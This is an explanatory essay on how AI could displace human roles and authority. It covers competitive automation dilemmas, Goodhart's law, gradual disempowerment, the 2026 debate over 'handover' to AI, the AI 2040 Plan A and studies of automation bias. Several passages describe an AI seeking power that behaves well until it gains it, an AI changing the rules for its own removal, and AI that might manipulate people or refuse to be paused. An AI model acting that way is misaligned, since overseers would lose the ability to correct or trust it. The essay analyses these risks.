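Giving AI systems the vote would change more, because an AI legislator would then be a fellow citizen and the argument from self-government would no longer exclude it. A company that could copy its AI a million times could then create a voting majority, so reserving seats in parliament for humans would matter much less than deciding who counts as a citizen. A conscious AI with the standing of a person might also have a claim to refuse a role that people had assigned to it, such as judge or soldier.

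## Why competition and optimisation remove human roles that people want to keep

Americans in Friis and Riley's survey strongly disliked the idea of AI in childcare, couples therapy and judging, but the public doesn't decide whom a nursery or a clinic hires. The people who do decide may share the public's view and automate anyway, because a rival may gain an advantage if they don't, or because they may have to meet a target that leaves out what the human added.

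### Two clinics that would both rather keep their doctors

Suppose two clinics compete for contracts with insurers, who choose mainly on price. Doctors at both clinics explain diagnoses to patients, and AI could do this for less. Each clinic makes a profit of $10 million a year, and its managers would give up $3 million of that to keep doctors in this role. If only one clinic automates, it can undercut the other and take $4 million of its profit. If both automate, neither wins contracts from the other, the savings go to the insurers, and each clinic still makes $10 million.

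The table shows how each clinic's managers value the result, in millions of dollars, with the first clinic's figure first. The figures include $3 million for the value of the human role to a clinic that keeps it.

| | Second clinic keeps doctors | Second clinic automates |
|---|---|---|
| First clinic keeps doctors | 13, 13 | 9, 14 |
| First clinic automates | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Each clinic does better by $1 million if it automates, whatever the other does. Both therefore automate and end up with $10 million instead of the $13 million they would have had if both had kept their doctors. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep the doctors wouldn't help, because each clinic would gain by breaking it. A law requiring both clinics to keep their doctors would give both managers what they want, though insurers would pay more.

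If the managers valued the role at $5 million, more than the $4 million at stake, both clinics would keep their doctors. The result also depends on who pays. If patients paid for themselves and cared more about seeing a doctor than about the saving, the clinic that kept its doctors would win customers. Competition therefore most threatens roles that benefit someone other than the buyer, such as a patient whose insurer pays.

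Two countries may both want a person to approve every military strike, but whichever side stops waiting for approval can fire first. No legislature has the power to make both wait.

### When workers are also customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) describe a similar dilemma among firms that care only about profit. Workers spend some of their wages on what these firms sell. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but shares the lost sales with its rivals.

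Suppose two firms can each replace a worker who costs $100 a day with AI that costs $60. Each replacement saves the firm $40 a day, but the worker's lost spending cuts the two firms' combined sales by $60, or $30 each. If only one firm automates, it gains $10 and its rival loses $30. If both do, each saves $40 but loses $60 in sales, leaving it $20 worse off. With ten firms, each would bear only $6 of the sales lost for every worker it replaced, so it would have a stronger incentive to automate.

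An agreement among only some of the firms would not fully solve this problem, and a tax on profits would not change which choice is more profitable. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales it costs rivals ($30 in the example). They acknowledge that if displaced workers find better-paid jobs, firms instead automate too slowly.

The figures above are deliberately stark. With the paper's illustrative values, a moderate amount of automation raises firms' profits but lowers workers' income, and firms in a very competitive industry automate twice as much as would maximise their profits. The effect is more plausible for a whole economy than for a single role, since a nurse spends little of her pay on hospitals.

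### What a score leaves out

An organisation can resist competition more easily when it can see what it would lose, but often it can't, because it judges itself by a score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study this problem in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it.

In another invented example, a health authority scores a hospital on cost and survival. The score rises by $1 for each dollar saved per patient and by $1,000 for each tenth of a percentage point added to the survival rate. Patients value having a nurse sit and talk with them at $100 an hour, but the score doesn't include that value. An hour of a nurse's time costs $60.

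| Per patient | Before AI | AI does paperwork and infection checks | AI also replaces bedside time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10,000 | $9,600 | $9,300 |
| Survival | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Bedside time | 5 hours | 5 hours | None |
| Gain in the score | – | $1,400 | $1,700 |
| Gain if bedside time counted | – | $1,400 | $1,200 |

A hospital that maximises its score will choose the last column, even if nobody has decided that bedside time is worthless. That choice saves $300 by removing bedside time worth $500.

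Before AI, the same score might have protected bedside time by accident. Nurses who talk to patients notice when one is confused or short of breath, so cutting that time would have led to more deaths and a lower score. Once AI monitors catch those signs, the hospital can take the nurse away from the bedside without lowering its score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm from optimising a measure depends on how far the measure can diverge from the goal in extreme cases. If some options score very well but are terrible for people, a hard enough search will find them. In milder cases, further optimisation is merely useless. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines a case in which the goal keeps rising with the measure, all the way to its maximum. But *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that training AI on an imperfect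 reward often made results worse beyond some point, in a wide range of simulated environments. Because better AI searches harder, it can make an incomplete measure more dangerous.

### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. Economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions could not work without people. If AI replaces people, the institutions no longer need them, and people become less able to steer the institutions. People could then lose their influence through many small replacements, a process called gradual disempowerment, without any AI seizing power.

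Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have that money because employers need their work. If AI does the work, less money reaches workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that wait for human approval to be outcompeted by firms that don't. Employers also have to meet minimum-wage and safety rules for people, while they have few equivalent costs for AI. Expecting automation can also speed it up, because people stop training for jobs they think AI will take.

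In culture, harmful ideas have always spread, but an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, an idea could spread without a healthy human community to support it. An early example is Sydney, a volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce the same persona in other companies' AI. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models reproduced it easily.

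States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers could also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxes AI companies and uses AI for policing would depend on its citizens much less. Apart from anyone's right to a human decision, one reason to keep some soldiers and officials human is that they can refuse an order.

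Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If wages collapse, the obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI and pay its citizens an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would get its revenue from AI and no longer depend on them.

### Relative and absolute loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people direct $80 billion of an economy's $100 billion in annual spending, and thirty years later they direct $160 billion of $1,600 billion, with AI systems directing the rest. People can buy twice as much, but they have suffered a relative loss because the share of spending they direct has fallen from 80% to 10%. The loss becomes absolute if people can no longer meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or if they lose basic freedoms.

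States that live on oil revenue are a common comparison, because they too need little tax from their citizens. In Saudi Arabia and Oman, citizens have fairly high living standards but little say in government, which is closer to a relative loss than an absolute one. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, wrongly includes both countries among its examples of oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

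Handing work to AI becomes permanent disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use the term in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, only when people have also lost any realistic way to regain influence. A hospital that replaces its nurses but could rehire them next year is in a much safer position than one in a country that has closed its nursing schools.

### Whether owners, voters and aligned AI could prevent it

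The informal notes *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argue that wages can fall without people losing economic power. Unless AI systems earn and keep money themselves, the income from their work goes to the humans who own them, and governments can tax it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Ownership is very unequal, though, and the notes accept that power could become extremely concentrated. They estimate that everyone losing influence even though AI does what people want is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but a nurse could still lose her job and her political influence to a few dozen people. Owners may lose power too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English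 landed aristocracy, who started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution.

AI could also help people defend their interests. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that represents them politically, and predicts that national leaders will have truthful AI advisers that would warn them if they were losing control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish another for breaking an agreement, unlike the clinics in the example, which chose only once. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that repeated dealings help less when rivals can't observe each other's automation or when automation is hard to reverse. Cooperation therefore seems more feasible among a few governments that allow inspections than among thousands of firms, although a government can impose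 binding rules on firms.

Even an AI that faithfully serves the hospital that owns it will cut bedside time if the health authority pays by the score. Patients would need AI working for them, and someone would have to provide it and listen to it.

Earlier automation usually left people better off, which is another reason for doubt. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to more complex ones, but AI may take those too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario includes feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it. People organise and fight back, and their expectations about AI can change what happens before it arrives. This is a convincing argument against treating the outcome as inevitable. But some forms of resistance depend on people being needed, such as strikes, which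 work only if the employer can't run the business without the strikers.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) questions whether humans were ever in control and doubts that AI systems in rival countries would collude against people. It expects checks and balances to continue. But people can lose roles without any collusion. Because the two clinics couldn't act together, they removed a role that both wanted to keep.

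### Attempts to measure the loss

Some of the best data so far concern individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, and some regretted sending such messages. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

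Moderate or severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users also gave these conversations higher approval ratings than average. A developer that trains AI on users' approval may therefore reward conversations that leave users worse off, which is a practical example of Goodhart's problem.

Measuring a whole society's loss of influence is harder. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture. One part of the index is 1 minus AI's weighted share of people's attention. If AI-made work took 40% of attention in music and 20% in news, and the two were weighted equally, this part would be 0.7. Other parts cover who selects what people see, how much time people spend with other people, and how varied AI-made culture is. A lower score wouldn't necessarily be bad, since people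 might prefer AI-made music.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person's loss as the difference between what she could have achieved alone and what she can expect to achieve with an AI adviser, judged by her original goals. For organisations, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend tracking how many humans are in the groups that can settle a decision, and testing whether the organisation could return decisions to people. That test may be the most useful for policy, because it could reveal a problem while there is still time to fix it.

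### What it could mean to restrict optimisation

The health authority could set a hard limit, such as at least five hours of bedside time per patient. It could do this without knowing exactly what the time is worth, which is why hard limits also suit rights, such as a defendant's claim to a human judge. The limit costs $300 per patient, even when the patient would rather sleep. Nurses might also meet it by filling in forms beside the bed. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a limit sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around it.

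Using several measures would be more flexible. If the authority added bedside time to the score at more than $60 an hour, the hospital would gain by keeping it. At $50 an hour, the hospital would still drop it, so the authority needs a roughly correct value. New measures can also go wrong in other ways. If the authority scored patients' approval, the hospital might learn to flatter patients. Even human power is a risky target. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes AI that would aim to increase people's power and share it fairly, but acknowledges that such AI might manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to let them pause it.

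Slower adoption would let the authority introduce AI in stages and stop when care gets worse. Karwowski and colleagues tested a similar method for training AI, which stops training before optimising an imperfect reward starts to do harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes quantilization, which limits how far a measure is optimised. But delay can also do great harm. In the hospital example, the first use of AI raises survival by 0.1 percentage points, so delaying it for a year would lead to 100 more deaths for every 100,000 patients.

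The authority could also give a senior nurse a veto over changes to care. She might notice a loss that nobody had thought to measure. But she would need time to examine each change, and she might block good ones out of caution or to protect her colleagues' jobs. Vetoes do the most harm when speed matters, as in air defence.

There is also a good case for leaving optimisation free. Even the last column of the hospital table is $1,200 per patient better than having no AI, so banning AI would do more harm than optimising an incomplete score. If a measure and the goal keep rising together, any limit makes the results worse. When people miss something that optimisation has removed, they can sometimes buy it back. If the hospital passed on its $300 saving, patients who wanted five hours of a nurse's company could pay for it, and those who didn't could keep the money. Limits are easier to justify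 for roles that individuals can't buy back, such as an answerable judge or an army that might refuse an unlawful order.

A limit also has to apply to competitors. If only one of the two clinics had to keep its doctors, its result would fall to 9 while its rival's rose to 14. A legislature can apply a limit to every clinic in the country, but governments that want to limit each other's use of AI would need a treaty and a way to check that the others were complying.

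## Deciding whether to hand authority to AI

A society could lose influence to AI without planning to, just as two clinics can lose their doctors when neither wanted to. It could also give AI authority on purpose, because it expected AI to use that authority better. In November 2026, leaders of the biggest AI companies began arguing in public about whether society should do this. Some of the confusion comes from using the same words for letting AI drive a car and letting it run a country.

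### Surgery, power grids, budgets and constitutions

The smallest kind of delegation covers one task. When a patient lets an AI-controlled robot remove her appendix, the removal is permanent, but the robot's authority over her ends with the operation, and the hospital can assign a human surgeon to the next patient.

An AI that controls a power grid has authority over a class of decisions. It continually adjusts how much each power station supplies and, in a shortage, chooses which districts lose power. The grid company can take those decisions back as long as it employs people who can run the grid without AI. If the last of them retired ten years ago, the company still has the legal right to switch the AI off, but doing so could cause a blackout.

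A parliament that let AI set the national budget would also be delegating a class of decisions, including how to settle disagreements about whose needs matter more. This could be harder to undo than the one-year term of most budgets suggests, because parliament would need the courts, the auditors and its own staff to notice a problem and act on it, and the AI would decide how much money they got.

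Constitutional change is at the far end of the scale. An AI with the power to amend the constitution could change the rules for removing it, so a single amendment could make every other delegation permanent. Giving an AI this power would be a handover, a deliberate grant of lasting authority over a society's direction. An AI that only drafted amendments for citizens to vote on would have far less power.

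A society can also depend on AI more than its laws suggest. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* cites a distinction by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In a "decision-handoff", AI systems make the decisions. In a "trust-handoff", AI systems could do people serious harm, and people trust them not to. A treasury could make a trust-handoff without a decision-handoff if its officials approved every payment themselves but relied on AI-written software that none of them could check.

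### The case for handover

Scott Alexander defended handover, or giving AI control, in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. Supporters of handover still put human interests first, but think the right AI might serve those interests better if it were in control.

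The essay compares five versions, which Parekh calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and removed governments it considered a threat to that republic. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave ordinary government to people and step in only to protect the constitution. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud.

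Alexander seems to favour the last version, according to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning its goals matched what is good for them, he would let it choose humanity's direction. He suggests prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". If the AI really were that wise and kind, any limit on it could only stop it from helping people.

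A more practical argument is that more people die when society refuses a better decision-maker. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, attributes this view to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and others. They think that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people can, refusing to let it take control becomes irrational or even unethical. Similarly, they argue that people should drive far less if self-driving cars prove statistically safer.

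This is a strong reason to delegate, but a weaker reason to make the delegation permanent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI takes over a country's health and safety decisions for 50 years. If it is as good as it seems, it prevents 10,000 deaths a year. If it has a hidden flaw, it causes 50,000 deaths a year. If the delegation is permanent, nobody can stop the AI. If people can revoke the delegation, they remove a flawed AI after two years, but they also wrongly take power back from a good one for five of the 50 years.

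| Chance that the AI is flawed | Average lives saved, permanent handover | Average lives saved, revocable delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 470,000 | 444,500 |
| 5% | 350,000 | 422,500 |
| 20% | −100,000 | 340,000 |

Permanence saves more lives only if the chance of a flaw is below about 2%.

Supporters of handover could reply that the example understates the danger of human control. If people took power back for five years and started a nuclear war in that time, the war could kill far more people than the AI had saved. Alexander makes a similar argument in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He argues that once AI is fully aligned, dangers such as broken treaties and nuclear war come from "misaligned humans doing bad things", so AI should have the final say over them.

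A society that doesn't hand authority to AI may also end up with something worse than an ordinary democracy. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* warns that if AI companies succeed in aligning their systems, a tiny group of people, or even one person, could for some months control the world's only superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Rule by an AI that cared about everyone might be better than rule by those few people. But the same risk is also a reason to spread control of AI among many people, and *AI 2040* recommends letting dozens of companies around the world catch up.

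### The case against handover

Teslo, a scientist and writer, moved to San Francisco in the autumn of 2026 and talked to people who build AI. One of them told her that he didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. She asks how most of humanity would ever consent to being ruled by an AI.

A referendum could justify handing authority to AI for a long period much more easily than handing it over permanently. In a permanent handover, the majority would be deciding for the people who voted no and for everyone born later, and none of them could withdraw. Constitutions also bind later generations, but they can usually be amended. Germany's constitution puts some principles beyond amendment, but democracy is one of them, so the restriction protects self-government rather than ending it.

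Teslo also finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover. Supporters might answer that one vote among tens of millions gives a person little control anyway, and that many people would trade it for a cure for cancer. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* expects aligned AI to keep asking people about their values, show them different proposals and use their answers. Such an AI might know what citizens want better than any parliament does. But citizens would only be advising it, and knowing what people would choose is different from letting them choose, as with consent to surgery. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei compares the question to old arguments about autocracy. Amodei says that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

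The argument from self-government is strong for constitutions and budgets but much weaker for the power grid. Citizens can govern themselves even if AI balances the electricity supply, as long as they decide who goes without power in a shortage.

Alexander's argument also assumes that people have already established that the AI is benevolent, and Teslo doubts that they ever could. An AI seeking power would have good reason to behave well until it gained that power. The best reply is that people might not have to rely on watching its behaviour. Alexander hopes that years of research, much of it done by closely guarded AI, could produce a more mathematical kind of AI that researchers could prove to be aligned. But a proof can only show that an AI meets a written definition, and the definition may leave something out, as the hospital's score left out bedside time. In the table's example, people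 would need to be about 98% sure that the AI had no serious flaw before making its authority permanent. Nobody can be that sure about today's systems, though Teslo's doubt does not show that such confidence is impossible.

Opponents also object that nobody could undo a handover that went wrong. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might themselves return power to people, for instance because they had finished a limited job, had concluded that people gave them power by mistake, or knew they were misaligned but were still honest about it. This depends on the AI's goodwill, which would be missing in the worst cases. The essay recommends keeping human institutions in place in case AI returns power to them. One reader replied that institutions can remain in place while their staff forget how to do the work, and that nobody would notice as long as the AI performed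 well.

Mowshowitz (2026) opposes handover in *Being Against Handoverism*, but he says every alternative he has seen is either worse or likely to collapse once superintelligence exists. The only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, anyone who rejects handover also has to support a limit on how capable AI becomes. But the lack of a good alternative is at least as strong a reason to wait as it is to hand over power.

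### What company leaders said in November and December 2026

After a mathematical breakthrough at Anthropic, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future" and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", though neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

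On 25 November, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. She also quoted Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. That month he also argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The headline referred to "surrendering human free will", but Mills quoted nobody at Anthropic proposing that.

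Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he believed in surrendering free will to AI. Castro reports that Amodei said Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they were also building products that automate more and more work. Axios stood by its report.

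Most of the remarks Mills quotes are consistent with Amodei's reply, because someone can want AI to make certain life-critical decisions without wanting it to govern. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to classify. It describes a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. That would be closer to setting a national budget than to driving a car, though Amodei offered it only as a possibility and said the AI's judgement could derive from human values.

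Some critics don't accept Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls support for handover "a reasonable inference from his writing" and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh, for example, lists Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown among those who expect a "handoff", though expecting one doesn't mean wanting one. Mowshowitz says the denial matches everything he knows of Amodei's public statements, and calls the Axios account uncharitable at best. The claim that Amodei wants a handover is therefore an inference, although quotations do support the claim that he wants to delegate some important decisions.

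It is also unclear how many people in the field want a handover. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that expecting a handover is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that only some people think it would be good. Based on conversations rather than a survey, Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, as does a higher share of people in core roles inside the companies.

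On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, because a limit that can keep rising doesn't restrain anyone until someone decides when it must stop. But the proposal could still cause long delays if developers really had to prove their safeguards first.

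### Arrangements short of handover

**AI as adviser** leaves every decision with people. Alexander imagines AI forecasters that help voters and politicians see what a policy would do. A minister could reject their advice, but she might struggle to justify that if it had been right a hundred times in a row. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. The minister could then still reject the advice, but she would have no good way to tell when she should.

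**Authority with an expiry date** makes people decide again whether to grant it. If a parliament let AI run the power grid for five years, control would then return to people unless parliament voted to renew the AI's authority. That is safer than a right to cancel at any time, because cancelling requires someone to start a political fight. But an expiry date doesn't help if nobody else can do the work by then. The AI, or the company that sells it, might also try to influence the vote.

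**A human veto** lets AI act unless a person objects. It can only block decisions, so a parliament that vetoed an AI's budget would still need somebody to write another. It also does nothing about actions the AI should have proposed but didn't. A separate problem is that people with a veto may not examine what they approve.

**Using AI to monitor other AI** could let people supervise systems that are too fast or complicated for them to follow. Mowshowitz describes the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones, so that no misaligned system becomes capable enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz says this would need a cap on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

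Parekh would rather have billions of AI systems working for billions of people than one or two AIs in charge. Having many systems would make it harder for any single one to take control. But a country still needs one budget and one set of laws, so people would have to agree on how their AI systems should settle disputes.

### The sequence in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a longer route called Plan A, which combines several of these arrangements and ends in a partial handover. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They find almost all the world's AI chips, move them to data centres that the other side can inspect, and make AI research public. In the early 2030s they let AI become more capable in steps, with the same ceiling for both countries. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the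 greatest human experts, and use it under heavy guard to work on alignment.

Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AI is aligned, they give it what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes the final say over nuclear weapons. Humans keep the "policy layer", so an American president would still make day-to-day decisions, but the AI would refuse to cooperate if someone attempted a coup or tried to launch missiles for no reason.

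Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare. But he and his co-authors also think waiting too long would be dangerous. Treaties break down, as the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia did. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a country using them in secret could build a dangerously powerful AI in somewhat more than a decade.

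The plan includes an unusual way to reverse progress if the agreement fails. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. Each country would then rather destroy its computers than let the other have them. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, which is broadly favourable, reports that Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, accepts the main risk. If the agreement collapsed and the computers survived, the extra data centres would speed up the race the plan was meant to prevent.

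Another critic, responding to the project's announcement, argued that a government that really believed in superintelligence would seize the AI companies, and that the scenario never considers this. In *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, Mowshowitz does not endorse the plan but thinks people should consider it seriously. Teslo calls the plan the most concrete account of handover, and she argues in her essay that even optimistic futures leave little room for self-determination.

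The division between the two layers is also less secure than it sounds, because an AI that controls the nuclear weapons has to decide what counts as a coup, and people would keep the policy layer only as long as the AI let them. A narrower version might let the AI block a launch but never order one. Governments could also adopt the inspections and the shared ceiling without committing to the last step, since the steps before 2040 leave people able to decide against it.

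### What governments have promised

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is only a proposal. Britain hasn't put it into domestic law either, because Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

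Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Remarks and separate summaries like these create no legal duty, and they don't set up the inspections needed to check a promise about military decisions.

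These statements are also vague about what human control means. A government could say it had kept control while AI ran its power grid and wrote its budget, as long as a minister had the legal right to stop the AI.

### A checklist for any delegation

A legislature, company or citizens' body can ask three questions about any proposal to give AI authority. If it can't answer all three, it should judge the proposal as if the handover were permanent.

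1. **Can it be reversed?** The AI must not be able to change the rules for ending its own authority. An expiry date helps, because power then returns to people unless they act.
2. **Who can reverse it?** The proposal should name a person or body that can act without the agreement of the AI or the company that owns it. If a parliament can cancel a contract only by paying more than it can afford, the company has the real power.
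3. **Would they still be able to?** They need the skills, money and information to take over in ten years' time as well as today. The best evidence is a rehearsal, such as having staff run part of the grid without AI for a day each year. If they fail, the company should retrain them before it gives the AI any more authority.

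## Keeping the human in a reserved role from becoming a formality

A veto over AI is worth little if the person who holds it approves everything. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to recommend who should get housing support, and the law says a caseworker must make the final decision. The AI has processed the applicant's whole file, but the caseworker has read only a summary. She has 200 cases in a seven-hour day, or about two minutes each. She can agree with the AI by clicking a button, but has to write a justification for her supervisor whenever she disagrees. Her managers blame the software if she approves a bad recommendation, but they blame her if she wrongly overrides it. Even a conscientious caseworker would probably approve almost everything.

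Some real offices come close to this. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefit claims. According to the official register of algorithms, caseworkers have the final say. But a member of a civil society group pointed out that the register couldn't show their working conditions, such as whether they were pressed for time or had to write a report for quality assurance staff to check whenever they departed from the tool's advice.

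Rubber-stamping means formally approving AI decisions without really scrutinising them. One cause is incentives like the caseworker's. Another is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. A doctor with this bias may follow wrong advice or miss a tumour because the software didn't flag it.

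In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents and argued against relying on such reviewers. Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding someone to click a button. Fourteen stressed that staff could use their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green found little evidence that people could provide the protection any of these policies promised. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

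Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame onto junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed careless investigators. The investigators should have checked the match, but they hadn't chosen the system, which the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

### Experiments with wrong advice

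Researchers can test human reviewers by planting errors in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original recommendations. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 23 points on the cases that contained them.

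Experience helps people catch AI errors, but not enough to make their review reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. However, the experimenters made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher share than a radiologist would meet in practice, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

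Other studies have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks like those in their own work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. Professionals are therefore at risk of automation bias, but probably less than the highest figures suggest.

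The design of the review also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Workers rejected fewer figures when they had to correct the ones they rejected. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Better AI will presumably make fewer obvious errors, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

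Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians again received advice with planted errors. Those who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 points higher. But the ratings came from three other AI models, so the physicians may only have learned when to trust a second AI system.

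### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who stops working unaided may gradually lose the ability to spot errors. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. It followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. The comparison covered 1,443 procedures, but differences in patients or season could explain some of the fall.

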